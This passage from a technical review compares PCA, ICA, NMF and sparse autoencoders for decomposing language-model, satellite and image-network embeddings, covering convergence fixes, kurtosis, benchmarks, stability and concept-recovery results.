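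Three components may also leave out much of a character. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, argue that a few high-variance axes capture the dominant behaviour but miss finer traits. Their method trains a classifier to tell whether a prompt contains a persona instruction, removes the direction the classifier used from all activations, and repeats this until a new classifier does no better than chance. The removed directions span the persona's subspace. They strengthen or weaken the persona by scaling the part of the activation in that subspace.

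On mathematics questions, this could cut Llama 3 8B's use of emoji by 54% or raise it by 71%, compared with 34% and 26% for a direction found by PCA on contrasting activations. But the rival methods add a fixed vector instead of multiplying what is already there, and Malik and ElSherief attribute the advantage to this difference. The comparison therefore does not establish that PCA missed part of the persona. For answering in Chinese, the PCA direction had a large effect of the wrong sign. The step meant to weaken the persona raised its score by 64%, and the step meant to strengthen it lowered the score by 35%. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the direction may simply have been reversed.

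## Independent components of language-model activations

Lu and colleagues averaged out most of the variation in a model's activations before they ran PCA. Researchers have also applied PCA and ICA to activations without averaging, using one vector for each token of ordinary text. Most of this work uses the residual stream, the vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. Each layer contains a small network called the MLP, whose units are the model's neurons.

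### An automated comparison in 2023

SAEs became the standard tool for language models partly because they won an early comparison with PCA and ICA. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, scored directions from each method with an automated test based on work at OpenAI:

1. GPT-4 reads five short passages on which a direction scores high, with the score of every token, and writes an explanation such as "legal terms".
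2. GPT-3.5 uses the explanation to predict the scores in five other high-scoring passages and five random ones.
3. The correlation between predicted and actual scores is the direction's interpretability score.

In a preliminary experiment, the group ran this test on an MLP layer with 2,048 neurons in Pythia-70M, a small language model. On average, SAE features scored higher than single neurons, but PCA and ICA directions did not. About the first 30 principal components were highly readable, but later ones were no better than neurons. The group scored only 40 to 150 directions per method and used the top-ranked ones for PCA, so PCA's average over all 2,048 components would probably have been lower.

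An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a distinct role and makes them a strong baseline. The residual stream has no such step, and Cunningham and colleagues found its coordinates no easier to interpret than random directions. ICA was the best alternative to the SAE there. SAE features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, about the same as ICA in layer 4, and only slightly higher than the alternatives in the last layer. SAEs with fewer features than the activation has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, so the SAEs' advantage did not come from having more directions.

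The results may understate how well ICA can perform. FastICA converged so slowly that the team fitted it on only about 4 million residual-stream activations, or 1 million MLP activations. Liu and Han point out that the team used a standard, unoptimised version that runs on ordinary processors.

Cunningham and colleagues also looked at which statistics of an SAE feature's activity correlate with its interpretability score. Variance, which PCA ranks by, had a correlation of only 0.02. Kurtosis had a correlation of 0.24 in their text but 0.15 in their table. Both kurtosis figures are low, but they favour ICA's criterion over PCA's.

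### Getting FastICA to settle

Liu and Han introduced ICA Lens, a set of tools for fitting and inspecting ICA components, in June 2026. They fitted ICA separately to each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using a million activations from random positions in ordinary text. With the usual procedure, ICA converged on only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers.

A few very large vectors cause part of the trouble. If 1% of the activations are 30 times as long as the rest, they contribute about 90% of the total squared length, so whitening and the averages in FastICA depend mostly on them. Liu and Han therefore divide every activation by its own length before centring, a step they call row normalisation, which reduces the long vectors' contribution to 1%.

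Normalising the lengths of embeddings discards any information those lengths contained. It also weakens ICA's invariance to linear maps, which makes ICA attractive for comparing networks. A linear map generally changes the lengths of different embeddings by different factors, so after normalisation a single matrix no longer relates the original embeddings to the mapped ones, and the ICA scores can change. Rotations and uniform rescaling still leave the scores unchanged.

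Another obstacle is that a few components may never converge. Standard FastICA stops only when every component has almost stopped changing direction between iterations, so one oscillating component out of 768 is enough to reject a whole layer. Liu and Han accept a layer if 95% of its components have converged, and mark the remaining components as unstable.

If ICA still fails on a layer, the number of components is halved and ICA is run again, down to a minimum of 16. The whitening step in standard FastICA then keeps only the principal components with the most variance, so ICA can search only the subspace they span in these layers.

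| Activations used | Raw, all must settle | Normalised, all must settle | Raw, 95% must settle | Normalised, 95% must settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

(Number of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers that converged, before any reduction in the number of components.)

With a million activations, normalisation and the 95% rule together raise the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 and reduce the total number of rounds by 21.5%. The benefit is less consistent in the other rows. With 100,000 activations, normalisation does not change the number of accepted layers.

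The first row shows that convergence is not evidence that the components are meaningful. ICA converged on nine layers with only 1,000 activations, far too few to estimate the components in 768 dimensions. With so few points, ICA can find an axis that separates almost any one of them from the rest, and converge on that axis.

For a later release, *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, the developers ran 50 rounds on each of the model's 26 layers and kept all 2,304 components per layer. This fixed number of rounds seems to have replaced the stopping rule. The software has to hold all the activations in memory at once. *Future projects*, a list of open problems on the project's website, describes this as a limit for models with about 27 billion parameters or more.

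### Kurtosis and context

Liu and Han compared the excess kurtosis of scores along three kinds of direction. It was close to the Gaussian value of zero for random directions, well above zero for directions from public SAEs, and highest for ICA's reading directions. ICA's result confirms only that the algorithm worked, since ICA searches for this property. The SAE result is more informative because SAEs are trained for sparse reconstruction, with no term for kurtosis.

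The comparison probably underestimates the SAEs because it uses their writing directions for reading. In the example with sentiment and formality, reading sentiment with its writing direction lowers the excess kurtosis from 7 to 4.3.

Liu and Han defined a component's effective receptive field (ERF) to measure how much text it depends on. They take the tokens, usually about 20, on which the component scores at least half as high as on its strongest example, with the same sign. For each, they rerun the model on that token alone, then add the preceding tokens one at a time, up to eleven tokens in total. The ERF is the average number of tokens needed for the component to rank among the 15 strongest again with its original sign. An ERF of 1 means the component responds to the token itself.

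Components in early layers mostly have small ERFs, and the share that depends on more context grows with depth. Components that depend on the most context are often most common in the middle layers. But every layer contains a mixture, and even the last layers have many components that respond to single tokens.

Components with high kurtosis tend to have small ERFs, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Liu and Han suggest that this explains why components with higher kurtosis tend to be more readable. A component that responds to one word is nearly always inactive but occasionally very active, and a reader can easily spot the word in its strongest examples. If so, automated scores partly measure how local a feature is. A component that responds to a theme across several paragraphs may be just as meaningful but harder to describe from short passages.

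### An audit of 150 components

To test readability directly, Liu and Han drew 50 components at random from each model and had expert annotators label the strongest-scoring end of each component. The annotators first examined high-scoring examples, then wrote sentences that should activate the component and similar sentences that should not. They gave 142 of the 150 components a usable label, 127 of them with high confidence.

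| Model and layer | Label | Confidence | ERF | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 0 | After | high | 1.0 | 298 |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | Gaming language | high | 3.2 | 31 |
| Qwen, layer 18 | Study protocol | high | 3.5 | 46 |
| Gemma, layer 13 | Refer back to one of two recent alternatives | high | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| Gemma, layer 6 | "71" in "No." | low | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-2, layer 2 | none found | unclear | 11+ | −1.1 |

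The sentence tests make the labels easier to refute than a list of top examples would. The "gaming language" component scored 21.5 on a token in advice about fighting a dragon in a video game, the highest of any component on that token. In a sentence with the same structure about leaving a dinner, it scored 0.16 and ranked 634th.

A second expert then checked the 127 high-confidence labels with new sentences. The expert fully supported 121 and partly supported the other 6, and often made the wording more precise. Because the expert saw the original labels first, the check does not show that two people would independently choose the same label.

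The sample also somewhat favours ICA because it included only converged components. Most seriously, nobody labelled random directions or SAE features in the same way for comparison. A determined expert who can test any number of sentences may find a defensible label for many directions, so we don't know how much of the 95% success rate is due to ICA.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows why such a control matters. It compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder kept its random starting weights. Classifiers using five features from the partly random SAEs performed within 3 to 8% of those using five features from the trained ones.

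Ten of the 150 audited components had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, and the annotators gave nine of those ten a low-confidence label or none. They did the same for only six of the other 140. Nearly Gaussian components therefore seem to be mostly leftovers that ICA has to return to fill the space. The annotators could see each component's kurtosis while they worked, which may have influenced their confidence.

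High kurtosis is a weaker guarantee that a component can be interpreted. One component with an excess kurtosis of 184 seemed to respond to a memorised string in a piece of code, but the annotators had little confidence in that description. Another, with a value of 75, responded to apostrophes in a pattern they could not identify.

### The word "bank" in four places

To see how components combine, Liu and Han wrote a paragraph that uses "bank" four times, twice for a financial institution and twice for a river's edge. GPT-2's input embedding of the word is the same each time, and the embedding's strongest components have labels such as "Bank, Mortgage", "Group, Team" and "Letter B".

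The four activations then diverge as the model incorporates the preceding text. By layer 10, the strongest components for the first financial bank include "Department" and "Investment". For a grassy bank where someone is sitting, they include "Crouch, Sit", "Body Movement" and "Area, Field". None of the components listed for the grassy bank specifically represents river banks.

The activation for the last river "bank" looks partly financial in layer 10, where "Department" and "Investment" are still among its five strongest components. The sentence goes on to describe earth holding the river in place, but GPT-2 processes text from left to right. The preceding text says only that the character first met a bank with counters and vaults and then "a bank", so the components are consistent with the context available to the model at that point.

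In another sentence, a "financial" component stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while most SAE features peaked on a single token. Liu and Han consider the methods complementary for this reason. Part of the difference arises because an SAE sets weak activity to exactly zero, while ICA scores have no threshold.

The decomposition also works on input embeddings, which do not depend on context. In Qwen's input embeddings, "king" and "queen" share a "Royal" component, and "queen" also scores high on "Woman, Female". In addition, "king" scores high on "Letter K" and "queen" on "Letter Q", a difference that the familiar analogy with "man" and "woman" does not reveal.

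### Classifying texts with a few components

SAEBench is a widely used set of tests for SAEs. Its sparse probing test ranks features by how differently they respond to two groups of texts, such as news articles about world affairs and other articles. It then trains a linear classifier on only the k highest-ranked features. Liu and Han used eight datasets and two layers from each model. They split each ICA and PCA score into a positive and a negative half so that the classifier could use each half separately.

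ICA came close to the public SAEs and did better than PCA in all three models. It also beat ITDA, which builds a dictionary of directions with little training. On one Gemma layer, it did better than SAEs restricted to smaller dictionaries.

The comparison with PCA is the clearest because, as with word vectors, full sets of ICA and PCA scores from the same activations contain the same information. ICA's advantage must therefore come from concentrating a concept on fewer axes.

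*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined SAEBench by repeating its tests with different random seeds, following SAEs through training, and using artificial data with known features. On the artificial data, sparse probing ranked SAEs in roughly the right order, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 when the SAEs could be expected to have learned at least some of the features involved. For single runs on one real SAE, however, two scores had to differ by about 3.5 percentage points to be reliably different when the classifier used one feature, and by 1.2 points when it used five. It is therefore credible that ICA scores close to SAEs in general, but small differences between their scores are unreliable.

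Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with a classifier for each of several classes. It sets the N features most associated with one class to zero and measures how much this damages that class's classifier compared with the others. Liu and Han found that ICA did better than public SAEs for small and medium N, but SAEs matched or outperformed it at larger N. At N = 500, the test removes about a third of GPT-2's 1,536 ICA half-axes but only a small fraction of an SAE's features.

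This second result deserves much less weight. Chanin found almost no correlation (−0.03) between TPP scores at N = 10 and how well an SAE recovered the known features. At N = 500, SAEs scored worse the longer they trained. At N = 50, scores from repeated runs on the same SAE had a standard deviation of 23% of the mean. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the test, and Liu and Han themselves warn against interpreting it in isolation.

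Even a reliable version of TPP would not show that the language model uses a component, because the test measures only the effect on added classifiers. Most of the audited components still need to be tested by intervening on them and measuring the effect on the model's output.

### How far ICA and SAEs agree

For each ICA component, Liu and Han recorded the highest absolute cosine similarity between its writing direction and any direction in a public SAE for the same layer. Most values were moderate. In the audited GPT-2 sample, they ranged from 0.10 to 0.75, with a median of 0.44, and the figures for the other two models were similar.

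Among about 30,000 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector would have a cosine of about 0.15 with it. The weakest matches are therefore no better than chance, but the typical match is much better. Still, two vectors with a cosine of 0.44 are 64 degrees apart.

An SAE feature can be a useful match for an independent component even when their directions differ considerably. The SAE feature closest to GPT-2's "after" component had a cosine of 0.44 with it, and was the most active feature in the SAE on the component's strongest example. For the weakest match in each model, the closest SAE feature did not activate on the component's strongest example.

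Matching components to SAE features can also reveal poor labels. Annotators labelled one Gemma component "female-centered narrative", but the nearest SAE feature had the public label "positive affirmations and encouragement". Liu and Han tested the feature on a sentence about a woman who loves books, travel and beauty, and its activity was 99.5. It fell to 77.0 when they made the person male, and to 40.75 for a man who loves cars and football. The public label does not explain these differences. Stereotyped interests seem to affect the feature's activity at least as much as the person's gender does.

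### What the first principal component absorbs

The long vectors that disrupt FastICA affect PCA even more. Their largest entries, called massive activations, are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few positions, often the first token of a text. Early MLP layers produce them, and they cause later tokens to attend heavily to those positions, largely regardless of the text.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. In GPT-2 it accounted for 97%, although only 1.4% of tokens had very long vectors. In these models, the first component mainly separates a few special positions from all other tokens. Word frequency similarly dominated the leading components of word vectors, but much less strongly.

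The first component's share of the variance depends on the layer and the choice of tokens. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, it was only 11%. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced the share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen 2.5 7B it was still 99.7% without that token.

ICA on raw activations would probably isolate this direction too. A binary score that is on for 1.4% of tokens has an excess kurtosis of about 66, which is higher than that of about four in five of the audited components. Kurtosis alone is therefore not enough to tell a concept from a quirk of the network's internal workings.

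A dominant component also makes reconstructions look better than they are. If it holds a share w of the variance and a method reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of the remaining variance ≈ unexplained share of the total ÷ (1 − w).

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen 2.5 7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance. The SAEs left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained, about 890 times the unexplained share of the total variance.

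To compare PCA with SAEs fairly, Delisle and Tan measured the error outside the first principal component. Fixed PCA used the next 64 components for every token, while adaptive PCA used the 64 components with the largest scores for each token. The SAE had four times as many features as the activation had dimensions and used at most 64 per token.

| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
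| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

(Share of the variance outside the first principal component that remains unexplained.)

SAEs explained more of the activations in every model. Part of their advantage comes from choosing different components for each token, as the results for adaptive PCA show. The rest comes from having more directions to choose from and from training them so that a few are enough for each token. The comparison slightly favors PCA, because the SAE had to reconstruct the first component with the same 64 features.

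### Features that rebuild the dominant direction

When ordinary SAE features represent the first component, many different combinations of them can reconstruct it exactly. For example, if the component lies along (1, 0), the features (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can reconstruct it because they add up to (1.2, 0), which points in the same direction. The SAE that Delisle and Tan used limits the number of active features but not the size of their activations, so its training objective doesn't favor one combination over another.

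Removing one feature of such a pair leaves nothing to cancel the other's second coordinate, which can badly damage the model's predictions. These features therefore appear very important when researchers rank features by this damage. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no close counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

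Delisle and Tan removed the first principal component before training and added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The procedure resembles Mu and Viswanath's deletion of leading components from word vectors, but it restores the component, which the language model depends on.

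Normalisation also reduces the problem. OpenAI trained a set of GPT-2 SAEs on activations centred and scaled separately for each token. For one of these SAEs, the unexplained share outside the first component was 10.9 times the overall unexplained share in the original activation space, but 1.03 times on the normalised activations. This supports ICA Lens's row normalisation, which Liu and Han adopted mainly because it helped FastICA converge.

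### How a basis can reconstruct worse and still probe well

Delisle and Tan did not include ICA in their comparison. With a fixed set of 64 components, no linear method, including ICA, can reconstruct the activations better than PCA, but ICA did outperform PCA in sparse probing.

The example with two concepts shows how both can be true. Suppose we can keep only one score. The leading principal component leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, while ICA's sentiment component leaves 50%, because it contains nothing about formality. But the sentiment score detects positive texts perfectly. A positive text of neutral formality and a formal text of neutral sentiment both score 2.83 on the principal component, and the two kinds are equally common, so a classifier given only this score can't tell them apart.

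Reconstruction error depends on how much variance a score accounts for, but classification requires a score that follows one concept. A concept that appears in one token in 10,000 usually contributes almost nothing to the total variance, so a method can ignore it and still reconstruct activations very well.

Whitening involves the same trade-off. Delisle and Tan cite Saraswatula and Klindt, who found that whitening activations before training an SAE improved sparse probing but worsened reconstruction. In Delisle and Tan's own experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B, whitening reduced the error outside the first component by 39% but multiplied the total error by 2.4. Whitening gives the dominant first component no more weight than any other, so training penalizes errors along it less.

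Better reconstruction does not guarantee more accurate probes. Removing the first component before training the SAE reduced its reconstruction error on the rest of Qwen's activations by about a third. But when Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 features from each version of the SAE, average accuracy over four text datasets differed by less than one percentage point.

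## PCA and ICA tested against other decompositions of the same embeddings

The studies of language models judged components by how well people could label them or how well they sorted texts. With satellite images, researchers can compare components with maps of what is on the ground. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) applied PCA, ICA, SAEs and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to the same frozen embeddings. Most of their results concern AlphaEarth, a Google model that summarises a year of imagery as 64 numbers for every 10-metre square of land. They repeated many of the tests on Tessera, which uses 128 numbers per square.

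### What NMF assumes

PCA represents concepts as directions of greatest variance, and ICA models them as independent, non-Gaussian sources. NMF models an embedding as a sum of parts that never cancel each other. It approximates the embedding matrix X by a product ZD, where neither Z nor D has negative entries. Each row of D is a part, and each row of Z lists how much of each part one input contains. AlphaEarth embeddings can contain negative values, so Benson and colleagues first subtracted each dimension's minimum.

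Non-negativity alone may not determine the parts. Suppose sentiment and formality never take negative values and have the writing directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), as before. Every embedding then has non-negative coordinates, so NMF can also reconstruct the embeddings exactly using (1, 0) and (0, 1) as its parts. The amount of the first part would be s₁ + 0.6s₂, a mixture of the two concepts.

### Why ICA and PCA reconstruct equally well

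Benson and colleagues let each method describe a pixel with about 16 numbers and measured how much of the variance its reconstruction explained. PCA, ICA and NMF used the same 16 components for every pixel. The SAEs had 1,024 features, of which about 16 were active on an average pixel. A control SAE had a frozen random dictionary, so only its encoder was trained.

| Method | AlphaEarth | Tessera |
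|---|---|---|
| 16 original coordinates | 0.325 | 0.124 |
| PCA | 0.696 | 0.519 |
| ICA | 0.696 | 0.519 |
| NMF | 0.684 | 0.503 |
| SAE with a random dictionary | 0.775 | 0.534 |
| Best trained SAE | 0.973 | 0.919 |

(Share of variance explained with 16 numbers per pixel.)

The scores for PCA and ICA agree because FastICA begins with PCA. Let the columns of V be the first k principal axes and Λ the diagonal matrix of their variances. For a centred embedding x, whitening gives z = Λ^(−1/2)Vᵀx, and ICA then rotates this to s = Wz. Undoing both steps gives

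x̂ = VΛ^(1/2)Wᵀs = VΛ^(1/2)WᵀWΛ^(−1/2)Vᵀx = VVᵀx,

because WᵀW is the identity. This is exactly PCA's reconstruction. The rotation W has dropped out, so the reconstruction error contains no information about whether ICA chose better axes than PCA. The result holds only if ICA looks for k components from the start. Fitting all 64 and keeping 16 would generally reconstruct worse than PCA.

As with language models, part of the SAEs' lead comes from choosing directions separately for each pixel. To measure this, Benson and colleagues kept the 16 largest of each pixel's principal component scores. These explained 0.88 of the variance on AlphaEarth and 0.72 on Tessera, closing the gap between PCA and the best SAE by about two thirds on AlphaEarth and half on Tessera. A large part of the advantage therefore does not require a bigger dictionary. Matching the number of active features also slightly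 favors the SAEs, because identifying which 16 of 1,024 features are active provides about 116 bits of information that a fixed list of components does not.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

NMF, as Benson and colleagues used it, gives at most one component per dimension, as do PCA and standard ICA. In the earlier example, when the plane of sentiment and formality also carries a third concept, such as urgency along (−0.6, 0.8), no linear score can respond to only one of the three. In general, if M concepts have writing directions in D dimensions with no special alignment, every linear score responds to at least M − D + 1 of them. For 100 concepts in AlphaEarth's 64 dimensions, that is at least 37 concepts.

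An SAE can do better because it has a threshold. Suppose each of the three concepts is either absent (0) or present (1), and the SAE has one feature for each concept. Each feature takes the inner product of x with its concept's writing direction, subtracts 0.6, multiplies by 2.5 and replaces negative results with 0. When only sentiment is present, x is (1, 0) and its inner products with the three directions are 1, 0.6 and −0.6, so the features are 1, 0 and 0. Formality alone gives 0, 1 and 0, and urgency alone gives 0, 0 and 1.

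The method fails when certain concepts occur together. A text that is both positive and urgent has the embedding (0.4, 0.8), for which the features are 0, 0.7 and 0, wrongly indicating a formal text. If concepts can vary in strength, the embedding itself is ambiguous, since 0.83 of formality plus 0.17 of urgency gives the same point. A dictionary with more concepts than dimensions therefore works well only if each input contains few concepts.

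### Selectivity, and a random dictionary that matches it

Benson and colleagues grouped the classes of 14 existing maps into 20 concepts, such as water, cropland and built-up land. They tested each component as a detector for each class by computing its AUROC, the probability that a random pixel in the class scores higher on the component than a random pixel outside it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. They counted a component as aligned with a concept if its AUROC was at least 0.65, or at most 0.35, for at least one of the concept's classes.

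The median coordinate of AlphaEarth was aligned with 12 of the 20 concepts, and the median principal component with 9. In one SAE, 88% of the active features were aligned with at most one concept, but most of these were aligned with none (80% of active features) and only 8% with exactly one. For the SAE with a random dictionary, the share aligned with at most one concept was 89%. Random controls had also done well on language models.

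Sparsity explains why. For a feature that is either on or off,

AUROC = 0.5 + (p − q)/2,

where p is the share of the class's pixels on which the feature is on and q the share of other pixels. To reach 0.65, p must exceed q by 0.3. With 16 of 1,024 features active, the average feature is on for only 1.6% of pixels, so few features can align with even one broad concept. The count therefore measures how rarely a feature is active more than what it represents. The SAE features that were most specific to a concept were also weaker detectors of it than the corresponding original coordinates, with an average AUROC of 0.75 against 0.84.

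In the study, at least one ICA component could detect 128 of 159 map classes on AlphaEarth at the 0.65 threshold, compared with 143 for PCA, 114 for NMF and between 87 and 126 for the trained SAEs. Covering fewer classes than PCA does not necessarily count against ICA, because an axis that is strongly active on few pixels rarely reaches the threshold.

A further test measured whether the places where a component scores high lie close together. PCA and ICA both scored 0.009, almost the same as a feature equally active everywhere (0.008), while trained SAEs scored 0.125 to 0.140 and the random dictionary 0.102. However, the test rescales every component's scores to run from 0 to 1. Most ICA scores are near zero, with long tails on both sides, so a typical score becomes roughly 0.5 and most places count as half active. Splitting each component into a positive and a negative half, as Liu and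 Han did for their classification test, would have been fairer to ICA.

PCA and the SAEs had more in common than one would expect from their scores. For five of AlphaEarth's six leading principal components, the closest SAE feature was one of the six with the most squared activity. These five pairs had cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.79, compared with about 0.41 for the closest of 1,024 random vectors. The matched features mostly encode a pixel's location, and because SAE activations are rarely negative, each feature covered only one end of a component, typically one region of the world.

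### Stability across subsets of the data

Another way to compare methods is to rerun each one on different data and see whether it returns the same directions. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* for three image classifiers, using images of one ImageNet class at a time. They compared PCA and NMF with k-means, which represents each embedding by the nearest of k cluster centres.

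| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of zero scores | Change between subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54–0.73 | 0 | 0.38–0.43 |
| NMF | 0.57–0.75 | 0.44–0.68 | 0.14–0.17 |
| K-means | 0.66–0.84 | 0.95 | 0.04–0.08 |

(Ranges over the three networks, averaged over ten classes. Lower is better in the first and last columns.)

PCA reconstructed the embeddings best, as theory requires, but its directions changed most from one subset to another. The covariance matrix suggests a reason. Suppose that two perpendicular directions have true variances λ₁ and λ₂ and uncorrelated scores. In a sample, the scores will have some small covariance c by chance. Ignoring errors in the variances themselves, this turns the leading axis away from its true position by an angle θ, where

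tan 2θ = 2c/(λ₁ − λ₂).

Each subset in the study contained 1,000 images. With that many Gaussian scores, c is typically about √(λ₁λ₂/1000). If the variances are 4 and 1, c is about 0.06 and the axis turns by about one degree. If they are 1.05 and 1, c is only 0.03, but the axis turns by 26 degrees. The sample variances also have errors of about 0.045 each, so the two components may swap order. The plane containing both axes can still remain stable, so comparing subspaces is often safer than comparing individual components.

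ICA does not need a gap between variances, but it has trouble when several sources are nearly Gaussian. This may be one reason many components of word vectors did not recur in Li and colleagues' repeated runs.

Fel and colleagues point out another weakness of PCA when all the images belong to one class. If every picture of a dog shows its head, the head adds little to the variance, so PCA may miss it. NMF can represent the head as a separate component.

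### SAE dictionaries that depend on the random seed

SAEs trained on the same data can differ between runs. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs four times on embeddings from DINOv2, a self-supervised image network, changing only the random seed. They then matched the dictionary vectors of two runs one to one so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. That average was 0.54 for a common type of SAE, which keeps only the largest activations, and about 0.93 for two variants of NMF. But the SAE explained 90% of the variance, compared with 55% and 67% for the NMF variants.

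The team suggests that, to a first approximation, half of the concepts survive a change of seed and unrelated ones replace the rest. The average similarity of 0.54 can't establish this, because it would be the same if every vector had a partner with that similarity. Either way, a researcher can't assume that an SAE feature would reappear in a second run.

To fix this, they build each dictionary vector as a weighted average of real embeddings, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The network had produced hundreds of millions of embeddings, so they averaged 32,000 cluster centres instead and let each vector deviate slightly from its average. This version had a stability of 0.93 and still explained 89% of the variance. Some of the stability may come from the starting point, since the published pseudocode always initialises the dictionary with the first cluster centres in the list. Runs that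 use the same centres therefore start with the same dictionary.

### Finding known objects in collages

Stable directions can still be wrong, so Fel and colleagues also tested whether each method could recover known objects. They made twelve sets of collages. Each collage showed four different objects from a pool of 9 to 20, such as types of gemstone. They ran the collages through four frozen image networks and gave each method as many components as there were objects. For each object, they then looked for the single component and threshold that best predicted its presence.

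Accuracy averaged over the four networks was 81.0% for PCA, 82.4% for ICA, 82.3% for the common type of SAE and 83.5% for a version of NMF that allows negative parts. The strict form of the archetypal SAE reached 95.8%. The other scores are less impressive than they look because each object is absent from most collages, so always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with nine objects and 80% with twenty.

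The collages also provide little excess kurtosis for ICA to use. A yes-or-no factor present in a share p of inputs has an excess kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6. With four objects chosen from 19, this is about 0.02, close to a Gaussian's 0, so kurtosis could hardly guide ICA to the right axes in sets of about that size. Ordinary photographs contain many rarer objects, for which the kurtosis would be far higher.

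### Explanations that help predict a model's answers

A component can score well on all these measures and still be of little use to someone trying to understand the network. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, tested usefulness by giving explanations of one model to a second model and asking it to predict the first one's outputs:

1. Apply PCA, ICA, NMF or an SAE to a text classifier's embeddings, and describe each component by the five words that activate it most. If the component can be negative, add the five words at the other end.
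2. Show a language model, such as GPT-4o mini, the classification task and the components that matter most for each class.
3. In some versions of the test, also show it example texts with the classifier's answers.
4. Give it new texts without explanations, and count how often it predicts the classifier's answer, including the classifier's mistakes.

The experiments covered five classifiers and four datasets, including film reviews and short biographies. Overall, NMF ranked first, SAEs and ICA tied for second, the classifier's unmodified coordinates came fourth, and no explanation came fifth. PCA came sixth and singular value decomposition last, so with GPT-4o mini, the components of greatest variance were on the whole less helpful than no explanation.

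Poché and colleagues suggest that PCA does badly because it packs information about all the texts into as few components as possible. The ten words that describe a component may then cover several unrelated themes.

The order below first place is less certain. In a smaller set of experiments with three language models as predictors, NMF again came first every time, but the untransformed coordinates beat ICA, and PCA did better than no explanation. NMF also faced an easier test. It requires non-negative embeddings, so the team could apply it to only two of the five classifiers, both of which they had fine-tuned to produce such embeddings. The SAE lacked recent improvements. Explanations clearly helped only when the team replaced class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". With the real names, GPT-4o mini seems to have solved the task without using the explanations. Nobody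 has shown that people would rank the methods in the same order.

### Using the network's own weights

PCA, ICA, NMF and SAEs use only the embeddings. The method of Doumanoglou and colleagues also uses the part of the network that turns embeddings into predictions. It learns a pair of directions for each concept, one for reading and one for writing.

The reading directions come from a kind of clustering. Each is the weight vector of a yes-or-no detector, and training favours detectors that give confident outputs and assign each region of an image to only a few concepts. To connect the detectors with the network's decisions, the method moves an image's embeddings to a point where every detector's output is midway between yes and no. It then trains the directions to make the network's prediction there as uncertain as possible. If the detectors have missed something the network uses, the prediction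 may remain confident, and training penalises that confidence.

The covariance formula for writing directions needs a correction when concepts exclude each other. Suppose every region of an image shows either a car or a tree, with writing directions a₁ and a₂, and each score is 1 or 0. The two scores always add up to 1, so the formula gives a₁ − a₂ for the car instead of a₁. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore apply the formula only to regions where the detector finds the concept. If the strength of the car signal in those regions varies independently of any remaining tree signal, the formula gives a₁.

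In an artificial test with three concepts, eight dimensions and two sources of noise, the method recovered all three detectors perfectly and the writing directions almost exactly. Without the correction, the writing directions were worse, even when the researchers supplied the true scores. The researchers report that on real image networks, the learned directions often did substantially better than PCA and NMF on measures of interpretability. Those measures compare each detector with regions that people have labelled, so they favour methods that train detectors for regions. PCA and NMF also had no access to the network's later layers, and the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to that access.

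### Testing whether an embedding has preferred axes

Every comparison so far assumes that the embeddings contain some axes worth finding. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a statistical test of this assumption for CLIP, against the possibility that the whitened embeddings form a perfectly round cloud, in which no rotation of the axes is better than any other.

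The test proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of the embeddings and keep the matrix U, which lists each image's component scores, all scaled to equal variance. Drop the first component, which mainly reflects the average embedding.
2. Measure how far the scores are from Gaussian, either by their average absolute excess kurtosis or by the highest value that any rotation can give to the varimax criterion, a related measure of sparsity.
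3. Rotate each image's list of scores by its own random rotation, and measure again. Repeat this many times.
4. Count how often the rotated data give a value as high as the real data. This share is the p-value.

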